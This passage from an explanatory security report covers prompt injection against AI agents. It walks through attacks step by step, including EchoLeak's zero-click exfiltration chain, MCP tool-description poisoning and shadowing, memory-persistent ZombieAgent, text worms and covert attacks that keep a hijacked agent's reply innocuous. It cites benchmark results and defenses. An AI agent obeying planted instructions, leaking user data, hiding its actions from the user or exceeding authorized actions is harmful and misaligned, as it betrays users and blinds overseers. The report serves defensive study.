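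The reasoning trace can leak data that the final answer leaves out, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, treats leakage during reasoning as a separate category. Encryption has not always protected hidden traces. In August 2026, Willison described an attack on the encrypted blocks that providers use to return the trace to customers' software. Researchers submitted a block from a strong model to a weaker model in the same family, which used the same key, and got the weaker model to write out the contents. A thief would have needed a copy of the block, perhaps from a shared session log. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported it.

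An agent can leak information without sending any text. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe whether a tool ran, the agent can reveal one bit by running it or not. The contractor could learn from that bit whether the firm has a cheaper offer from a rival.

### Why a long task leaves more to steal

A chatbot with no tools or memory can leak only its instructions and the current conversation. By the ninth pass on Friday, the mail assistant's context may hold a week of mail and several internal files, all collected for the manager's summary. A single tool call could send any of it without the assistant opening anything unusual first, so a monitor watching for suspicious reads would find none.

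*Takedown* (2025) describes a coding agent that keeps details of the user's workspace and the contents of open files in its context by default. The agent can also fetch web pages without the user's approval, so an attacker can make it send that material out in a web request. If other flaws let the attacker read arbitrary files, the same route could expose the rest of the user's system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent as a higher-value target as it takes on more of the user's work.

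Long-term memory can let the theft continue in later tasks. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a file the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organization's mail, files and chats to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Labs found in January 2025 that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the path the data took:

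1. The attacker sent an employee a long email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. The email repeated its instructions under headings for many common office topics, which made Copilot likely to retrieve it.
3. The model followed the instructions. It chose the most sensitive item in its context and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server.
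4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a format that lists the address separately from the link's text. The attacker had the model use this format for an image, so the employee did not have to click.
5. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the secret to the attacker's server.

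In the email, the attacker also asked the reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions came from. Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. After the model wrote the address, ordinary web software sent the data out.

Microsoft made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on June 11 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly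 added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some settings, which would remove the untrusted text as well.

Aim called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind because it required no specific user action and did not tightly limit what could leak. Leaks through images predate EchoLeak. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting one to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. That May, Microsoft restricted which images Bing Chat could load, using the same kind of browser rule that EchoLeak later bypassed in Copilot.

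### Checking an address before opening it

EchoLeak got past a list of approved domains because a service on the list forwarded requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many legitimate sites similarly redirect visitors. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation.

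The check relies on a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software looks for it in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

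An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the contractor's paragraph made the assistant add the firm's lowest acceptable price to a web address, the resulting address would probably be new, so the check would catch it.

But an agent can also reveal information by choosing among addresses that are already public. Suppose an attacker's site has N indexed pages, and the agent opens k of them in an order that the attacker can see. If the agent can open a page more than once, its choices can carry up to:

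k × log₂ N bits

With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each visit by the agent reveals one character, or about 5.2 bits. With 1,000 pages, a single visit could reveal a three-digit price.

This trick predates the published check. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes a version that could send ten characters per prompt, because ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses. OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, so Radware gave it a ready-made address for each character. Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

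The index makes the trick harder, since the attacker's pages must already be in it. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red that a large website probably has 36 indexed pages already. He also suggests caching pages briefly or preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either defense would disrupt a message with repeated letters. An attacker could use a separate page for each character in each position, as Radware did to preserve the order, but a ten-character message would then need 360 indexed pages.

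Anthropic's web-fetching tool had a related gap because it could open links on pages it had already fetched, as well as addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026, Willison described an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer by getting Claude to spell them out through nested links, one letter at a time. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

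OpenAI claims only that its check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address. The page may still contain false information or planted instructions, and a user who dismisses the warning can still release the data. Checking addresses also doesn't stop leaks through an email, a shared file or the arguments of an approved tool.

### Leaks through an approved tool

An agent can do the right task with the right tool and still send data it shouldn't. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented customer profiles. Each model had to prepare a product offer and could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The test's rules prohibited including any of these details in the tool call, but the tool had fields for them, and a planted memo claimed they were required.

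The researchers used six levels of pressure, from no memo to a claimed override by a compliance lead, and four levels of privacy rule, from no rule to one that named the forbidden fields and took priority over any memo. They ran each of five models once on all 24 combinations, for a total of 120 sessions. They counted a session as a leak if the tool call contained an exact copy of at least one forbidden value. The table shows the number of leaks out of six sessions for each model and rule.

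| Model | No visible rule | Share only what is needed | Four fields forbidden | Ban takes priority over memos | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Half of the sessions leaked, and these exposed an average of 3.25 of the four values. Among sessions with a visible rule, 40 of 90 leaked. Under the strictest rule, the DeepSeek models never leaked, but each Claude model still leaked at least once. These numbers are too small to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5's leak count may also be too low, because the researchers scored only tool calls that the software could read, and ten of the model's 24 responses contained none.

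The study doesn't show how much the planted memo contributed, because the published results don't separately report the one-sixth of sessions that had no memo. Some models may fill in whatever fields a tool offers, even without a memo. The researchers also put the task, rule, profile and memo into one labeled prompt and captured the tool calls without running them, so the leak rates may not apply to a working agent.

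In a separate test, Dong and colleagues checked for a subtler leak, whether a customer's income affected the product tier that the model chose. They found no such effect in 60 calls by the two DeepSeek models. The test could have detected one, because both models used income every time when the rules allowed it to determine the tier.

The models' written responses did not reliably show what their tool calls contained. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaked more than any other model, often discussed making exceptions to a ban. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions but never wrote that they were making one, so a monitor that looked only for such statements would have missed all of their leaks. To catch them, software has to check the arguments of each tool call before the tool runs, using rules about which data may go to which recipient. Information-flow control aims to do this.

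## How does injected text lead to actions nobody authorized?

A hijacked agent can do more than steal data. Suppose the mail assistant's developer adds a shell, a tool that runs commands on the manager's computer, and lets the assistant create and change files there as well as send email. The contractor's paragraph could then cause an action that the manager never authorized in four ways:

- The assistant picks the wrong tool. The manager asks for a summary, and the assistant runs a shell command that deletes the delivery records.
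- The assistant picks the right tool but fills in the attacker's values. The manager asks it to email the summary to the finance director, and it puts the contractor's address in the recipient field.
- The assistant makes a series of calls that each look harmless. It searches the mail for the price negotiations, saves them in a file of background notes, and attaches that file to a routine reply to the contractor.
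- The assistant changes something that will steer later sessions. It saves a note that the contractor's invoices need no review, and the harness loads that note every Friday from then on.

A single attack can combine several of these. Depending on the type, catching one would require checking the choice of tool, the arguments of the call, the whole sequence of calls, or the files and memory the assistant leaves behind.

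### Instructions in a tool's description

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, tools come from separate programs called servers, which outsiders can publish. When a harness connects to a server, it loads each tool's name and description into the model's context.

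In its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, describes two attacks it demonstrated on the coding agent Cursor that April. Both used a tool described as only adding two numbers. In one, the tool's description also contained instructions to read the user's private access key and a settings file, and to pass their contents to the tool in a spare text field. Cursor followed these instructions when it used the tool. It asked the user for approval first, but the approval window did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

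In the other attack, Cursor also had a trusted email tool from a different server. The attacker claimed in the adding tool's description that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's email there, even when the user had named another recipient. The attacker didn't control the email tool or its server, and the model didn't have to call the adding tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The only sign in Cursor's log was the recipient's address in the email tool call's arguments.

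The mail assistant would have the same weakness if the manager installed a tool from an unknown supplier, such as a currency converter. Reading the converter's description before installing it would help only a little, because a server can change its descriptions after the user approves them.

An attacker can also offer a malicious tool that competes with a legitimate one. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), agents always chose a malicious tool whose name was nearly identical to that of a harmless one. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), a description that claimed its tool was the best option succeeded more than 70% of the time, though with only ten runs per attack. If the mail assistant chose a fake version of its send-mail function, it would give the summary to the attacker.

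### Wrong tools and wrong values

Invariant Labs showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each of its 1,348 test cases paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool description. An attack counted as a success only if the model called a different, legitimate tool to do the harm. Across 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%.

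Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the poisoned tool's description set a rule for some other task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to detect because the call still matches the request. For example, the manager expects Friday's email to the finance director, and only the address is wrong.

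Injected text that works in a tool result may fail in a tool description. When Wang and colleagues moved injections from an older benchmark into tool descriptions, they succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, compared with 41.8% for injections written for descriptions. The older injections contained only a command, while the new ones also specified when to act and included a plausible reason. These additions matter because the model reads a description before it has any occasion to follow it.

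Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, by 22 to 35 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 14.0% to 41.8%, although Jia and colleagues found that reasoning made the same model safer against text planted in tool results. A rule in a tool description may look like legitimate guidance, and reasoning may make a model better at remembering to apply it, but neither study tested this. Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable, but the Qwen3 rates did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, they were 41.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

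The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned description. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The scoring did not count this as a success, but it would still worry the user.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on three newer ones. A plausible tool name led them to call a malicious tool in 55%, 50% and 12% of runs, while a very long description did so in 35%, 0% and 72%. The third model resisted the name best but the description worst, so testing only one trick can give a misleading picture of a model's safety.

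### Attacks spread over many steps

Most studies of tool poisoning test a single round of interaction, as *SEAL* (2026) points out, but real agents work over many. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark of longer attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. One language model plans each attack, another writes the text and revises it in response to what the agent does, and a third judges whether the attack succeeded.

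In an attack called task injection, the planner splits the attacker's task into separate tool calls and invents steps that connect them to the user's task. In one example, the user asks the agent to read a web page. The page says the agent needs some codes from a colleague's inbox. A message in that inbox leads to another page, which reports a fake error and presents changing the membership of the firm's Slack workspace as the fix. Each step seems to follow from the one before, so the agent never sees an abrupt order to abandon its task.

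Jiang and colleagues compared this with a one-shot attack, a single planted message that asks the agent to do the attacker's task first.

| Model | One-shot attack | Attack over many steps | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
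| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.1 would have looked almost immune in a test with only the one-shot attack. Besides taking more steps, the longer attack adapted its text to the agent's behavior, and in the published example it imitated the markers that separate messages. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the success rate rose to about 80% as the attacker planted text in more turns, up to five. Adding turns helped more than additional rewriting, though it also gave the attacker more chances.

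The contractor would need to control several things that the assistant reads, and could do this by editing the delivery schedule, sending an email and putting up a web page. One common defense, repeating the user's request after every round, did not help on Qwen-3. The attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the defense and 93.1% without it. A separate model trained to detect planted instructions reduced the success rate to 6.9%.

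*AgentLAB* also includes a test called tool chaining, in which the attacker breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking calls and requests them one at a time. The attack succeeded 73–96% of the time on all six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that models often fail to recognize harm spread over several calls. But the attacker in this test is the user, whose requests the agent is supposed to follow, so the test doesn't measure how often a third party could get an agent to make those calls.

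### Where the planted text appears

An agent can follow planted text only if it reads the text before finishing its task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) tested this with 20 office scenarios, each designed to need three tool calls. Rashidi placed an injection in one of the first five tool results and ran GPT-4o-mini once for each scenario and position. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the injection was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth.

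Most of the fall occurred because the agent had already answered. Rashidi's counts separate the runs in which the agent got as far as the planted text from those in which it stopped earlier:

| Position of the planted text | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

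The agent followed the injected text in 12 of the 18 runs that reached it in the first position, 4 of 7 in the second and 2 of 7 in the third. These are too few runs to tell whether the model becomes more resistant later in a task.

Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 67% of the successful attacks. That would be a poor rule for the mail assistant, because it has to read every relevant message and file to write its summary and will probably reach the delivery schedule wherever it comes in the sequence. None of the 20 scenarios needed more than three calls, so the study provides little evidence about longer tasks like this one.

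Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the planted text in any position. With the text in the first tool result, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs and so never received the injection, which accounts for part of its apparent safety. In the other 11 runs, it used tools and did not comply.

The wording of the planted text may matter as much as its position. In the first position, text that gave GPT-4o-mini a new persona succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, while a plain request succeeded in 5 of 20. Rashidi reports no significant effect of wording, but compared each version only with one that claimed authority. Comparing the persona text directly with the plain request gives a p-value of about 0.004, which would be significant even after correcting for the six possible pairs of wordings.

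### Attacks the user doesn't notice

If the mail assistant's reply mentioned that it had emailed the negotiations to the contractor, the manager could at least respond. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often an agent's final reply fails to reveal a successful attack. They call such attacks covert. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments agreed well with those of people on a sample.

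Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. After carrying out the attacker's task, the agent went back to the user's task in 68% of the covert runs, but in 71% of the others it stopped and wrote its reply. They explain that an agent's reply tends to describe whatever it did last.

They then designed an attack to exploit this. The planted text is written to look like a follow-up from the user, with instructions to do one more thing first and then resume the original request. They tested it in August 2026 on 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, with no defense in place. The table compares it with the earlier attack that was best at staying hidden. The figures in brackets are the share of all runs in which the attack succeeded and the reply did not reveal it.

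| Model | Earlier attack | New attack | User's task done correctly, without an attack and under the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% (29.7%) | 55.4% (36.0%) | 89.7% → 35.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% (11.8%) | 32.5% (23.8%) | 50.5% → 36.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% (9.8%) | 38.5% (17.9%) | 70.1% → 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% (34.7%) | 47.8% (38.5%) | 73.2% → 45.6% |

Hidden successes rose on every model, mainly because more attacks succeeded. On three of the four models, the new attack hid a slightly or clearly smaller share of its successes than the earlier one, which also told the agent to return to the user's task. That instruction's effect is clearer in a test where Lee and colleagues added it to an attack that lacked it. On Llama-3.3-70B, total success rose only from 32.1% to 37.5%, but hidden success rose from 2.6% to 26.3%.

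The last column shows that an agent can return to the user's task and still get it wrong. In an ideal covert attack, the user receives everything they asked for and has no reason to investigate. In many of these runs the user did not receive everything, and a missing or incorrect answer might make them suspicious even if the reply never mentions the planted task.

The attack was weakest on the office tasks, which most resemble the mail assistant's work. It succeeded in 10–33% of those runs and stayed hidden in 6–25%. If the attack stayed hidden, the manager would receive an ordinary summary and would have to check the sent-mail folder or the log of tool calls to find out what else the assistant had done.

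### Changes that last beyond the session

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection now resembles malware. It uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that make a model carry out malicious actions with an application's permissions. It divides an attack into seven stages, known in security as a kill chain. One stage is persistence, in which planted instructions survive to affect later sessions.

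They distinguish two forms of persistence by how the text gets back into the context. Retrieval-dependent text stays in an email, document or calendar entry until the application looks it up again. The contractor's paragraph already persists in this way, because the assistant may open the same schedule next Friday. Retrieval-independent text is stored in the application's own long-term memory, which the harness loads whatever the user asks about. ZombieAgent, the attack that hid in ChatGPT's memory, is an example.

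An assistant that can write files can also store such text in them. Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions or settings at the start of every session. If the mail assistant had such a file, the contractor's paragraph could include an instruction to add a line that makes the assistant send a copy of each summary to an outside address. The edit might look routine, and the manager would have no reason to connect it with the delivery schedule.

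Memory guarantees that the model will read planted text, but the model may not act on it. Brodt and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the text will become active again. *AgentLAB* tested whether an agent would act on such text by hiding false user preferences in emails, code comments and product pages. The agent stored them as memories and later received a request that it would normally refuse or handle with care. In one example, the user asked it to post each line of a file online. The memories made it seem normal to do so without checking for private data, and the agent posted the user's social security number.

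These attacks succeeded in 34.6–67.3% of cases. They succeeded 38.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every task injection. The two tests used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a model that resists injected text on a web page can still act on injected text saved to its memory from one.

### Spread from one agent to another

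Planted text can spread if an agent copies it into something that another agent will read. The contractor's paragraph could contain an instruction for the mail assistant to copy the whole paragraph into the weekly summary. Colleagues would receive it from the manager's address, and their assistants might then copy it into other messages.

In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm (a program that copies itself from one system to another) made of text. An infected email caused an assistant to copy the instructions into its outgoing mail. The recipient's assistant stored that message with its other email and could retrieve it later. In October 2024, another team spread instructions between the agents of a single system. AgentHopper, shown in December 2025, used shared code repositories to spread between coding agents.

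Brodt and colleagues group these cases under lateral movement, a security term for an attacker's progress from one system to others. They count 11 varied examples among the 36 incidents and studies they reviewed. In four, the instructions copied themselves or passed between agents. Others include an assistant that opened a second application on the same device, and a coding agent that inserted a backdoor into software for other people to install. A backdoor can do serious harm without carrying instructions to another model.

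### Which promptware stages researchers have demonstrated

Brodt and colleagues classified the 36 cases, which date from February 2023 to January 2026, by the stages each included. They ran no experiments.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's training or the application's controls | 33 |
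| Reconnaissance | The model surveys its tools and data to decide what to do next | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain available for later use | About half |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the hijacked agent | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The agent leaks data, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

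Each of the seven stages has appeared in at least one demonstration, but no single attack has included more than five. The claim that one attack could complete all seven is therefore an inference from separate demonstrations.

The evidence for reconnaissance is especially weak. In the one demonstration, from August 2024, the attacker typed the prompt directly into the application. Brodt and colleagues suggest that text on a web page could likewise make a model explore an application the attacker knew nothing about, but none of their 36 cases shows this. It is plausible because a model already has its tool descriptions in context and can reason about how to use the tools.

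In the two examples of command and control, the attacker could change the goal after the initial injection. In October 2024, instructions in ChatGPT's memory told it to keep checking a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands. In January 2026, Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetched new instructions from an attacker's server, though only within one session.

Brodt and colleagues also report that attacks have grown more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026 had at least four. However, they selected prominent cases, and newer products have more tools and memory for researchers to exploit. Their definitions also raise the stage counts. They count EchoLeak as persistent because its email stayed in the victim's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, which is true of almost any attack by email.

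An attacker who can get an agent to run code may not need promptware for the later stages. In demonstrations, planted text made Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin run ordinary malware, which then connected to the attacker's server. If the mail assistant used its shell to install such malware, the malware would keep running even if the manager erased the assistant's memory and closed the session.

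## How does the damage grow as an agent can do more?

The damage from prompt injection depends on how often an agent follows planted text and on what the agent can then do. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), broad access to tools increases the damage from a single injection, while narrow permissions reduce it but leave the agent less autonomous. A simple formula shows how large the effect could be:

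Expected loss per year = 365 × N × q × o × c × L

An agent reads N items each day, such as emails, files and web pages, and attackers have poisoned a share q of them. The agent obeys a poisoned item with probability o. If it obeys, it completes the attacker's task with probability c. A completed attack causes an average loss of L.

### Three versions of the mail assistant

Suppose the firm is choosing between three versions of the mail assistant. Version A only writes summaries. Version B also drafts emails and payments, but the manager has to approve each one. Version C sends emails and makes payments by itself all day. The inputs in this table are invented, so only the comparison matters.

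| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read per day | 50 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share poisoned | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of obeying | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of completing the attacker's task | 90% | 8% | 80% |
| Loss from a completed attack | $100 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1.64 | $29.20 | $29,200 |

Version A reads 18,250 items a year. About two are poisoned, and it obeys one roughly every 55 years. Version C reads 73 poisoned items a year and completes an attack about every 20 months. Like Version C, Version B would complete 80% of the attacks it obeys, but the manager stops nine out of ten.

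C's expected loss is about 17,800 times A's, because C reads 40 times as many items and loses 500 times as much per attack. Its slightly lower completion rate reduces the ratio only a little. If better training made C obey poisoned items a tenth as often, its expected loss would fall to $2,920, still about 1,800 times A's loss with the old model. To match A's loss, C would have to obey only about one poisoned item in 1.8 million.

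### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats the share of poisoned items as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. With these inputs, each planted item costs C's owner an average of $400 (1% × 80% × $50,000) and A's owner 90 cents. If attackers gain roughly what their victims lose, and a tailored email costs a few dollars to write, C is worth attacking but A isn't. Attackers would then send C more planted text and write it more carefully, which would raise q and o. If q rose tenfold and o fivefold, C's expected loss would be $1.46 million a year.

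The formula also leaves out how losses cluster. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 10,000 firms that run version C. If each copy responds independently, about 80 complete the attack and the total loss is about $4 million. If all the copies obey or ignore the email together, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that 8,000 firms lose a total of $400 million. The average loss is $4 million in both cases, but the second is far harder to insure or recover from. Real copies probably fall in between. Jia and colleagues found that some models nearly always respond the same way when rerun from the same point, but firms differ in their mail, tools and settings.

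An average loss can also mislead when a few attacks cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 completed attacks on C cost $1,000 each and the last costs $49 million. The average is still about $50,000. But one firm would see the large loss about once in 1,700 years, so the average in its own records would almost certainly be $1,000 per attack, or $584 a year.

A real attack on Cline, a coding tool, shows how an agent with a small job can do a lot of damage. Cline used an agent only to sort incoming problem reports, but the agent shared credentials with the system that releases the software. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) recounts that a prompt injection against the agent led to an unauthorized release of the tool, which had millions of users.

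### What each kind of agency changes

Agency can increase through more tools, wider permissions, longer tasks, memory or less human review. These affect different parts of the formula:

| Change | Factors it mainly raises | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| More tools | q, c and L | A browser exposes it to strangers' text, and a shell gives it more ways to do harm |
| Wider permissions | c and L | It can email anyone instead of only colleagues |
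| Longer tasks | N and c | It reads a month of mail and has time for an attack with many steps |
| Memory | o | A saved note gives the same planted text another chance in each session |
| Less human review | c and L | Nobody stops a payment, or notices it before the next audit |

Few studies test these effects by changing an agent's powers while keeping the model the same, and those that do are mostly small. Most studies compare different models or defenses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that researchers have paid little attention to whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need.

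The most direct test of how permissions affect the damage is Hagverdiyev's *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026). Five small open-weight models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and each read a planted instruction along the way. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it unchanged under both broad and narrow credentials, so any difference in the outcome had to come from the permissions.

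The models made 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. With broad credentials, 1,649 of these ran, and between 8.9% and 37.8% of all valid decisions were harmful, depending on the model. With narrow credentials, none ran. In the formula, o stayed the same and c fell to zero. The narrow credentials never blocked a request that the task permitted.

The zero was nearly guaranteed, however, because Hagverdiyev wrote a list of permitted actions and resources for each task and used it both to decide which requests were harmful and to set the narrow credentials. The experiment shows that the software enforced the list correctly, but not that a developer could write such a list for a mail assistant with varied work. It also doesn't cover attacks that misuse a permitted action, such as putting a false delivery date in the summary. On six AgentDojo tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24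 runs with broad credentials and none of 24 with narrow ones. The agents completed the user's task in five runs with broad credentials and six with narrow ones.

Security engineers call this kind of exposure the "blast radius". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs new authorization. By this definition, a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce the blast radius, because the agent's credentials still work.

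**Human review.** *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents, some with attackers and some without, as offline tests. Without added defenses, five current models caused harm in 18–33% of sessions. In a subset of the tests, a simulated user had to confirm actions, and none of the 135 sessions ended in harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in only 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defense. The two groups contained different mixes of tests, so confirmation may not explain the whole drop.

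The simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and never got tired or distracted, as a real reviewer might. In *From LLM to agentic AI* (2026), the security consultant Christian Schneider argues that review has failed if people are approving hundreds of requests a day. Web agents can easily produce that many, because each click or form may need approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that this creates a heavy approval load for a basic web agent. If version B's manager approved everything without reading it, B's expected loss would rise tenfold, to $292 a year.

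An agent's memory can make it more likely to obey injected instructions, even if nobody has planted anything in that memory. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B with and without a library of learned skills. The user asked the agent to deal with a post, and an outsider had added a line asking it to give an external account access to the leadership team's confidential channel. The agent gave access in all six runs with the skills and in none of the six runs without them. The skills told the agent to carry out each item in order but didn't tell it to check whether the user had authorized it.

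Memory also gives planted text more chances to work. If version C saved a malicious note, loaded it in 100 later sessions, and had an independent 1% chance of obeying it in each one, the probability that it would obey at least once would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that ignores a note once will often ignore it again in a similar session.

More tools give an agent more ways to do harm, but they don't always make it easier to hijack. On Qwen-2.5-7B, *SEAL* tested an attack that had been automatically tuned for an agent with three tools. The attack still had moderate success with four or five tools but failed completely with 20. Retuning it with larger sets of tools raised its success rate with 20 tools to 67%. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly what tools the target has.

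*AJAR* (2026) tested jailbreaks, a related kind of attack, and found that giving the target model tools reduced the success rate of one attack from 91% to 78% but raised that of another from 51% to 56%. The researchers suggest that tool calls interrupted the first attack, which depends on gradually steering a conversation. An injection in a document doesn't need a long conversation, so tool calls may not protect against it.

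**Task length.** A longer task exposes an agent to more text, but there is little good evidence on how much this raises the risk. Rashidi limited GPT-4o-mini to three, five or seven turns and concluded that the limit made no difference. However, a summary chart in the same paper contradicts this conclusion, with success rates of 10% for three turns and 65% for five or seven. The tasks were also short.

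### Security by incompetence

An agent can obey planted text and still fail to do what the attacker wants. *WASP*, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, measured obedience and attacker success separately. It ran agents on working copies of Reddit and the software-hosting site GitLab. The attacker could post comments and similar content but couldn't change the rest of the site. The attacker's goals included deleting a project, changing the user's email address, and creating an access token and sending it to an outside site.

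A language model judged whether each agent had been diverted from the user's task, and a program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows four of the agents, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Agent's model | Diverted, out of 84 cases | Achieved the attacker's goal | Share of diverted runs that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 0 | 0% |
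| GPT-4o | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 3 | 7% |
| o1 | 72 | 14 | 19% |

The agents often clicked the wrong thing, got confused, or drifted back to the user's task. The researchers called this "security by incompetence" and expected it to weaken as agents improved. o1 was diverted most often and also finished the attacker's task most often, but the models ran in different harnesses, so the table isn't a clean comparison of their abilities.

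A second test of o1 shows that when an agent obeys injected instructions less often, harm doesn't necessarily fall by the same proportion. When the researchers moved the agent's standing instructions from the system role to the developer role, the number of diverted runs fell from 72 to 49, but the number that achieved the attacker's goal fell only from 14 to 13. The formula predicts about 10. The change may mainly have prevented attacks that would have failed anyway.

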